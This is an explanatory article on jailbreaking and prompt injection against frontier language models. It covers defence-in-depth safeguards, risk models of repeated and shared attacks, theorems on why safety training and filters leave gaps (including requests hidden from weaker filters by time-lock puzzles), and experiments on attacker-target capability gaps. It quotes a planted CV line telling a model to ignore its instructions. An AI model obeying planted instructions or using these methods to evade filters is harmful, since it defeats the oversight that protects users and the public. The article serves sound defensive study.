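# Jailbreaks, stronger frontier models and public access: why safeguards come under growing pressure and what defenders can do

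## What jailbreaks, safeguards and open access are

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chat assistants and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by searching the web, running code or operating other software. Much of what the models can do is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a payment system could help a programmer repair it or a thief exploit it.

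Safeguards, also called guardrails, are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm, including training the model to refuse, automatic filters, monitoring and account controls. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. In red-teaming, authorised testers try to break a system's safeguards so that its developer can measure and repair them. Their usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets real help from the model.

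### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak can be narrow or universal. A narrow one unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. For example, if a cooking assistant's maker has forbidden it to give any recipe with nuts, a user might find a wording that produces a recipe for walnut cake but doesn't work for marzipan or satay sauce. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked requests, such as a passage of text that, pasted in front of any request, makes the assistant answer as though the nut rule did not exist. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts a universal technique with the one-off case in which a model happens to say something toxic.

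Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, treats a single biology answer that gets past one defence as a lesser concern. This is because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to make progress.

Testers disagree on how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from a nonprofit that compares the safeguards of different companies, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for two versions of one model, sets a stricter standard, under which the user must be able to deal with the model as if it had no safeguards at all. The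 UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, also considers the quality of the answers. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts count a strong universal jailbreak only when the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. "No universal jailbreak found" can therefore mean different things. For example, an attack that worked on 60 per cent of the harmful requests in a domain would still be worrying, but it would not count as universal under FAR.AI's rule.

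The danger of a jailbreak depends on more than its breadth. Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak that unlocks only these requests as minor. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published shortly afterwards scores four things: the breadth of a technique, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, the ease of finding it, and uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming, as the example does, that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

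### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user wants something forbidden, whereas in prompt injection the hostile text often comes from a stranger. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter asked for nothing improper, and the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

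The trick can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text. A database can keep commands and data separate, so a programmer can prevent it from running data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in its design marks where the instructions end. David C doubts that developers will ever remove the problem completely, and advises them to limit what a model can do once it has been compromised this way.

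Authors don't use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. Many also write about direct prompt injection, in which the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make an assistant reveal them. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) sorts the cases by the attacker's authority. A jailbreaker is a legitimate user whose objective is forbidden in any context. A direct injector is a legitimate user who contradicts the developer, and the author of a planted document has no authority to give instructions. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), sorts them by aim, so that injection hijacks the system's task, while jailbreaking obtains content that policy forbids. One attack can do both, as when a planted document steers an agent into an unsafe action. For public access, the attacker's identity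 is probably the more useful test, because closing an account stops a jailbreaker, at least for a while, but doesn't stop an attack planted in a web page.

### One request and the layers it passes

Suppose someone types "What is protein?" into a chat application. A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, reads the request and judges whether it looks dangerous. It has little more than the words to go on, so it can block harmless requests or let dangerous ones through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* used this question in June 2026 to illustrate how strict the filters on Claude Fable 5 were. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, which are harmless requests that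 a safeguard blocks. A block on Fable 5 triggers a fallback, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice.

A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still refuse it because of its own training. The model works from material that the input filter may not have, such as the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached files. It normally lacks information about who is typing and why, but companies can supply a little of that from outside. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so that the model refuses a broader range of risky computer security requests.

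Other classifiers can check the answer while the model is writing it. Those that OpenAI uses on GPT-6 Astra monitor activations, the numerical signals inside the model. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text streaming to the user while a separate check runs. An output check examines the answer itself. This helps when a user disguises a harmful question as an innocent one, because the answer still has to contain something useful to the attacker, which is harder to hide.

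The last layer looks for misuse over a longer period and after the model has responded, so it cannot take back an answer the user already has. OpenAI warns that users may split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several conversations, accounts or tools. No check on a single exchange would catch this. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar strength for 30 days so that reviewers have the records they need to find such patterns. Companies can then ban an account. For serious cases, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes a deeper investigation and, where conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, a report to the police.

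Security engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. Their strength depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, one in a thousand would get through if the misses were independent, but one in ten would if all three missed the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. Assuming independence is still optimistic, because attackers search for inputs that get past every layer at once.

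### Who gets access, and to what

Access is open when a person needs no vetting to get it. That covers two very different arrangements.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Most of the layers just described then disappear. UK AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, that users can switch off any additional monitor, and that the developer cannot patch a weakness in copies on other people's machines.

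With a public app or programming interface (API), the model stays on the company's computers. Users send requests and receive answers, while the company controls every layer and can change a filter overnight. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples, which gives them a way to weaken its refusals that ordinary users lack.

Trusted access gives verified users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to their *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies apply for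 whole teams. In these programmes, identity checks partly replace the filters applied to the public, so a stolen account is unusually valuable.

Finally, a developer may keep a model for internal use. Few people can then attempt a jailbreak, but the developer still has to guard against theft and against harmful actions by the model itself. Before OpenAI let its staff use GPT-6 Astra widely, it encrypted the stored copies, ran a restricted trial period and set up monitoring that alerts people who can halt the work.

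Models can move between these arrangements quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic limited that level of capability to a handful of organisations, then began selling a safeguarded public version less than three months later.

### How files, tools and agents add places to attack

A system's attack surface is all the points where someone can try to make it misbehave. For an early chatbot, that was more or less one text box. Images add another. OpenAI tests its models on forbidden requests that combine a picture with text, because a filter that reads only the text would miss part of the request. Files and web pages let third parties put text into the system, as with the CV.

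In a long conversation, an attacker can learn from each reply and adjust the next message. One of OpenAI's tests uses an automated attacker that does this over several turns, and the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. A filter that judges each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes agents, where tool results, retrieved passages and the model's intermediate reasoning can all contribute to a gradual jailbreak.

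Tools also make failures more harmful, because a deceived model may send an email or delete a file instead of only producing bad text. David C suggests that designers assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

### Three claims and an objection

The worry about releasing strong models to a large public combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

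Jailbreaking a stronger model can do more harm. FAR.AI argues that the maximum possible harm rises as models improve in chemistry, biology and computer security, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* holds that the stakes go up with every release. Anthropic adds that criminals will try harder to get help of this quality because it is worth money to them. But not every jailbreak of a stronger model does more harm. A narrow jailbreak of the strongest model provides no uplift if it yields only what a weaker model gives freely.

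When a model has more users, more people probe it for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* refers to a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though that figure doesn't show how many of them try to break it. A few skilled people may matter more than a large number of other users, particularly if they publish what they find. Some users also report weaknesses to the company.

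Defences may not improve as fast as the models they protect. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to ensure that any jailbreak is either narrow or takes a lot of effort or money to find. On that view, how much it takes to find a jailbreak is a more useful measure than whether one exists. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies invest, so defences could keep pace with models at some companies but not others.

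Smarter models may, however, be harder to fool. OpenAI says a model that reasons before it answers can apply the company's rules to the case at hand and better resist attempts to get round them. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks in computer security, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also introduced new robustness training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from greater intelligence. UK AISI had found no strong evidence by late 2025 that general capability alone makes models resilient. It says capability could weaken safeguards, because a strong model may follow a language or encoding that the weaker system monitoring it does not understand. Attackers can use AI too, so resistance may depend on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacker and the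 model under attack. That gap need not change if both sides improve together.

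## Theory: why capability and numbers of users raise the pressure

### Expected harm

The harm to expect from misuse of a model over a year is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = attempts × success probability × harm per success

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of attempts, success probability and harm per success to turn safeguard test results into a decision about whether to release a model. Suppose a new model raises the harm per success tenfold and attracts twice as many attempts. The success probability must then fall twentyfold to keep expected harm the same, for example from one attempt in 100 to one in 2,000.

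An attempt succeeds when someone does the damage. To do that, the person has to jailbreak the model and then turn its help into a working attack, and a stronger model may make this second step easier too. If it doubles the chance that someone with a jailbreak goes on to succeed, the chance of getting past the safeguards has to fall fortyfold rather than twentyfold.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names these effects separately: "efficacy uplift" is a higher chance that an attack works, "volume uplift" is a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift" is the ability to go after richer or better defended victims. It also treats the number of attempts as the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. Public access adds attackers and automation adds attempts per attacker, so a single release can raise all of these factors.

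The inputs are uncertain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general method in which experts estimate each factor and a simulation combines the uncertainty in their estimates. Clymer and colleagues call their version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The product is probably more useful for seeing how much one factor must change to offset another than for predicting damage.

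Only part of the harm in the product counts against the model. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm they would expect if the developer had never released the model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) does something similar for each task, using a weak model that refuses nothing as the baseline. A tenfold rise in harm is therefore plausible only on tasks that are too hard for freely available models.

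Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards mainly as a source of lost time. They ask how long a novice would persist with a harmful project and how much of that time the safeguards would take up. Someone who is willing to spend 100 days but loses 60 to refusals and closed accounts has the same chance of success as someone who works for 40 days with an unguarded model. A safeguard that people can break may still prevent most of the harm if breaking it takes long enough.

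### Many tries at a small chance

With a large public, even a very rare failure will probably happen to somebody. If each try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard fails on average once in 100,000 tries, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent over 100,000 tries and 95 per cent over 300,000. To keep that chance to 1 per cent over a million tries, the developer would need a safeguard that fails about once in 100 million.

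Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the weakness. A developer who sends 1,000 test requests, each with one chance in 100,000 of getting through, will see no failures 99 per cent of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolate from the ten most dangerous requests. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of misuse cases. Such forecasts give a developer some warning, although the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

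Repeating a harmful request can matter even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. When they sent each request once, an automatic grader that checks for specific and convincing answers found no successes. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, the grader found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those successes may be grading errors, which also become more likely with repetition. A grader that wrongly passes one harmless answer in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of wrongly passing at least one of 100 harmless answers.

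All of this assumes the attempts are independent. Clymer and colleagues make the same assumption about misuse attempts and concede that some of their model's assumptions are false. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so the formula understates the danger. It overstates the danger when 100,000 people paste the same text into a model that always gives that text the same answer, because together they have made only one attempt.

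### Easy and hard targets

Even if tries at any one request are independent, some requests are much harder to unlock than others. Suppose an attacker wants 100 different forbidden answers, and the average chance of success per try is 1 per cent. If all the requests are equally hard, 100 tries at each will unlock about 63 of them. Now suppose ten of the requests have a 10 per cent chance per try and the other 90 have one chance in 100,000. The average is still about 1 per cent, but 100 tries at each will unlock only about ten. To unlock about 67, the attacker would need 100,000 tries at each.

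Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this kind of variation to explain a puzzle in earlier jailbreaking data. For any single request, the chance that it stays blocked falls exponentially, shrinking by the same proportion with each try. But averaged over many requests, success followed a power law on most of the models. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share still blocked by the same factor, so each further gain takes many more tries than the last.

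If requests' chances of success on each try are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still blocked after n tries is 1/(n + 1), which is 10 per cent after nine tries and 1 per cent after 99. If every request had an even chance of success on each try, fewer than 1 in 500 would be expected to remain blocked after nine tries. The share falls more slowly in the mixture because the easy requests succeed first, leaving the harder ones.

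The general result concerns requests whose chance of success on a single try, p, is close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues measure the shortfall from complete success as the negative logarithm of the average success rate. Once most requests have succeeded, this is nearly the share still blocked. They prove that, for a large number of tries k, the shortfall falls as k^(−b) if the density of requests near p = 0 follows p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. A small b means that many requests have a very low chance of success. With b = 1/2, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to cut the blocked share tenfold. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the same pattern when the chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

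The one exception, the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B, fits this explanation. Every request eventually got past its safeguards within the experiment's limit on attempts, and success rose faster than a power law. But Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the power-law pattern may partly reflect how researchers build tests, since they deliberately choose problems of varying difficulty. Real attackers' requests may therefore not follow the same curve.

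How soon safeguards first fail depends largely on the requests that are easiest to unlock, so a large public may find some failure within days of a release. The time an attacker needs to unlock nearly everything depends on the hardest requests, and safeguards on the best protected subjects may last for years.

### One discovery, many users

The assumption that attempts are independent fails most seriously when people share what they find. Suppose two services each face 100,000 misuse attempts a year. On the first, each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, so about 100 succeed every year. On the second, every attempt fails unless someone publishes a universal jailbreak, after which every attempt succeeds. If the chance of publication just before the year begins is one in 1,000 and nobody repairs the fault, the average is also 100 successes, but almost every year has none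 and the rare bad year has 100,000.

As the number of users grows, someone is more likely to find a universal jailbreak, and more people could use it. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one in a given month. The chance that somebody finds one is about 1 per cent among 10,000 users and 63 per cent among a million. If finders tell everyone, this hundredfold rise in users increases the expected number of people with a working jailbreak more than 6,000-fold. If finders keep their discoveries to themselves, the expected number rises only a hundredfold. Most people with a jailbreak will do nothing harmful with it, but Clymer and colleagues note that a misuser can get one from a finder who is not a misuser.

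How much harm a jailbreak causes depends on how long it keeps working. Clymer and colleagues simulated a service whose safeguards suddenly fail because of a universal jailbreak. Risk rose gradually, because novices in the simulation needed a long time to complete a harmful project. It took three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer who repaired the fault or restricted access within one month would have acted in time.

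Those three months come from example settings, not from observation. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. This seems optimistic, since a technique known to work could attract people who would not have searched for one. Sharing does help the defender in one way, because if thousands of people depend on the same technique, one repair stops them all, while private techniques might each need their own.

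### Why safety training leaves gaps

We have so far taken the success probability as given. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why it stays above zero in carefully trained models, and most later discussion starts from those reasons.

One of these is called competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can look for a request that makes them conflict. The cooking assistant that must not give nut recipes, for instance, has also learned to finish any recipe it starts. If a request gets it to start a nut recipe, that habit conflicts with the rule.

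The other is mismatched generalization. Developers train a model on an enormous range of text, then use a much narrower set of examples to teach it to refuse. The cooking assistant may have learned Welsh in its general training but seen refusals of nut recipes only in English. It could then answer a request in Welsh for a nut recipe instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Most methods worked on only some requests, but at least one worked on each model for every one of 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' own red-teaming. For a further 317 requests, at least one method worked 96 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 99 per cent of the time on Claude. Role-play attacks all failed on Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack worked.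 The graders counted on-topic answers as successes even if they were inaccurate, so these rates are weak evidence of how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problems of competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, which stays the same as the model grows. Mismatched generalization may get worse, because safety training has to cover each new skill. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read a certain text encoding, so attacks in that encoding failed on it but sometimes worked on GPT-4. Role-play attacks, however, worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. Only experiments can settle the net effect of greater capability on a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks.

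*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* calls for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, a filter will miss text that only the model can read.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for the two causes was indirect, because companies do not disclose how they train their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them "a prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for failure are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that tests combining several attack techniques support mismatched generalization as a cause.

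### A proof about training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not remove it, a user can always bring it back.

They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's distribution over possible texts, P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The proof assumes that α is above zero, however small. It also assumes that the two parts differ enough that each further sentence from the ill-behaved part provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which part it came from. Finally, it assumes that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt.

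In the proof, a prompt works as evidence. A language model continues text in the manner of what came before, so a prompt typical of the ill-behaved part shifts weight towards that part. Suppose the odds of the ill-behaved part start at one in a million and each sentence multiplies them by ten. Six sentences make the two parts equally likely, and a few more make the ill-behaved part dominant. If better training had made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, with starting odds of one in a billion, the attacker would need nine sentences to reach even odds, three more than before.

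Under the theorem, a prompt of length (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved part's. Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but a long enough prompt still works. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only a further (log n)/β of prompt length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more, because each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for the well-behaved part.

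Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues ran a partial test. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Prompts drawn from this copy made the original model behave badly too after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. The behaviours they tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Adopting a bad attitude does not give a model the knowledge to carry out a difficult attack, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than any estimate of serious harm. The theorem also concerns a model on its own, without a separate classifier that could block a suspicious prompt.

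### A proof about filters

Such a classifier could stop dangerous requests it cannot read by blocking every unreadable message, though this would annoy people who write in rare languages. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does not remove the demand for parity in the worst case, because a dangerous request can look exactly like an ordinary one.

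One proof concerns filters that read prompts before the model does, run much faster than the model and cannot see its internal workings. It assumes that the filter must let ordinary prompts through and that there are many different ordinary prompts. Under these conditions, the proof establishes that for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation, which adding more computers does not speed up. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Ball and colleagues consider a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish this puzzle from random digits.

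Ordinary text can carry such a puzzle because generating text involves random choices among plausible words. The proof uses the puzzle's digits to make those choices, so the result reads like any harmless prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the request inside. A fast filter that could spot such a prompt could also tell the puzzle from random digits, which the proof assumes no fast filter can do.

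Real filters are usually weaker than the models they guard, because a large filter would add cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that external filtering cannot succeed with far fewer resources than the developer spends on capability. They also tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. One missed 34 per cent and the other 79 per cent, and simple encodings raised the miss rates to as high as 88 and 92 per cent. This suggests that the gap in power between filter and model matters in practice, at least for small filters.

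Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters that read the model's answers, and it covers even filters more powerful than the model. But it requires a specially constructed model and a kind of harm that takes far more computation to recognise than the filter can perform. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build when an answer is plainly dangerous, as weapon instructions might be.

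### What the proofs leave to the defender

These are worst-case results. Wolf and colleagues prove that a suitable prompt exists if their assumptions hold, and Ball and colleagues prove that no weaker filter works for every possible model. If the assumptions are right, perfect protection of these kinds is impossible. Neither proof shows how much effort an attack on a particular product would take, so expert testers have to measure that.

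The theorem is narrower than some news coverage suggests. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as one that should hold for any filter-based system, but the model in the proof has a special routine for finding and opening puzzles. In their paper, Ball and colleagues admit that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". They reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on an outside filter alone, but it has less force against a company that builds a filter for one model it knows well.

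Their other reply is that contrived security weaknesses have sometimes become real ones. In 2016, an attacker took more than 60 million dollars by exploiting a flaw in the Ethereum blockchain platform that had seemed only theoretical. This precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but it does not show that today's models contain the weakness used in the proof.

A developer can also monitor the model's activations, which the theorem about prompt filters does not cover. The model has to unlock a hidden request before following it, and a monitor might detect the request at that point, though the theorem does not guarantee that it would.

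Most importantly, the proofs cover whether a harmful prompt or answer can get through, but not what happens to the attacker while trying. Suppose each try has one chance in 100,000 of success and one chance in 1,000 of getting the account closed. An attacker with one account has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever succeeding, because closure is 100 times as likely to come first. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Detection is therefore much more effective when new accounts are hard to open.

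Closing accounts does little to stop 100,000 different people who each try once. The developer has to notice the first successful jailbreak and fix the flaw before the method spreads. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. This can work when an attacker needs weeks of help. If a few answers are enough to cause the harm, the fix may come too late, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

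## Experiments: are stronger models easier or harder to jailbreak?

There are theoretical reasons to expect either answer. Experiments suggest that a model's strength matters less than the attacker's strength and the work the model's developer has put into safeguards.

### Attackers and targets of different strength

In one of the largest experiments, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues used 22 language models to try to jailbreak 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025). The targets ranged from very small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, to OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of early 2025.

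Most safety-trained models refuse to help with jailbreaking, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed the attacking models' safeguards. The attackers then used four methods that imitate human testers, such as role play, persuasion and gradual escalation over a conversation. The requests were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if a model that took no part in it judged that any of up to 25 tries got real help.

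Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose roughly linearly with its score. Scores in psychology and other social sciences predicted success better than scores in mathematics and natural science. They speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, though a correlation cannot establish this.

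Stronger targets were harder to jailbreak. The best result that any attacker achieved against a target fell as the target's exam score rose, slowly up to about 62 per cent, which was the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that. A curve of this shape explained 83 per cent of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83) after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that resisted far better than their scores predicted. In a further test with requests about catastrophic harm, attacks succeeded more often, but stronger attackers still had more success than weaker ones.

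### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues needed a measure of the capability gap to predict how a given attacker will do against a given target. The difference between the two models' exam scores would be misleading, because each point gained near the top of the scale removes a larger share of the remaining errors. A model that improves from 50 to 59 per cent removes less than a fifth of its errors, while one that improves from 90 to 99 removes nine tenths.

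They therefore convert each score p with the logit function, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes about 2.2 and 99 per cent about 4.6. The capability gap is the difference between the two converted scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, they then fit a straight line that relates the gap to the attack success rate, which they convert in the same way:

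logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

The line becomes a sigmoid when converted back into percentages, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 100 per cent. The slope k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal ability.

Panfilov and colleagues use this curve to forecast how often human attackers will succeed against future models. They assume that a human attacker would score 89.8 per cent on the exam, and take k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 as typical values. The human's converted score is 2.175. A target model that scores 95 per cent has a converted score of 2.944, so the gap is −0.769. The formula gives 1.73 × (−0.769) − 0.79 = −2.12, which corresponds to success on about 11 per cent of requests. The same human would succeed on 31 per cent of requests against a model of equal ability, and on less than 1 per cent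 against a model that scores 99 per cent.

The direction of this trend is more reliable than the percentages. The paper's appendix also lists k and b for individual targets. Without the four early Llamas, the medians are 1.45 and 1.23. With those values, human attackers still succeed less often as targets get stronger, but the decline comes much later. The human would succeed on 77 per cent of requests against an equally capable model, 53 per cent against the model that scores 95 per cent, and 9 per cent against the one that scores 99 per cent.

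### Will human attackers really lose ground?

No humans took part in the experiment, so the forecast assumes that people behave like a language model with a high exam score. But people can learn a trick on one request and reuse it on the next, while the attacking models started afresh each time. The attackers were also fairly weak by later standards, and less capable than all the closed models they faced.

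The exam will also become less useful as scores approach 100 per cent. With the forecast's values, a rise in the target's score from 95 to 98 per cent cuts predicted human success from 11 to about 2 per cent. A few ambiguous questions, or some training on similar ones, could account for a three-point rise, so it is weak evidence that a model has become five times harder to jailbreak.

Early Llama models show that general capability can be a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks. According to the individual fits, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on less than 2 per cent of requests against Llama 2 7B, but on about 94 per cent against the much more capable Qwen2.5 72B. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models were too ready to refuse, since they sometimes rejected harmless requests, and that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B against attacks. Later Llama models returned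 to the general trend. Heavy safety training can therefore outweigh a large difference in capability, but a developer can lose that advantage in its next release.

The curve also leaves out safety classifiers and account controls, so a product with good filters may be much harder to attack than its model's exam score suggests.

The forecast's most serious problem may be that it holds the attacker's ability fixed. A person can cheaply remove the safeguards from a strong open-weight model, use it to write the attacks, and switch to a better one when it comes out. Suppose a company keeps selling the same model, which scores 80 per cent. With the forecast's values, an attacker model that scores 60 per cent would succeed on about 8 per cent of requests, while a later one that scores 85 per cent would succeed on 45 per cent. UK AISI, citing outside data from 2025, put open models four to eight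 months behind closed ones. With that lag, a closed model that stays on sale for a year could be attacked using stronger models that are freely available.

### Why capability explained so little in another comparison

In December 2025, Davies presented a comparison in which a model's capability hardly predicted its resistance to attack. The data came from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and UK AISI held in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private records. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and each model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

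UK AISI compared how well attacks selected from the competition worked against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but differed substantially in resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more secure.

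Both results can be true because they mostly answer different questions. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one developer has trained its model heavily against attacks. Stronger attackers will do better against both models, so each will have its own clear capability-gap curve. But the two models will differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. If many developers differ in this way, a model's capability will predict little about how hard it is to jailbreak.

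The R² of 0.83 also comes from a comparison of targets, so this can't be the whole explanation. Panfilov and colleagues included much weaker models, which makes any effect of ability easier to see. But if the relationship were a straight line with the same scatter in both studies, the range of abilities in the competition would have to be nearly seven times narrower to reduce R² from 0.83 to 0.097. Other differences probably matter too.

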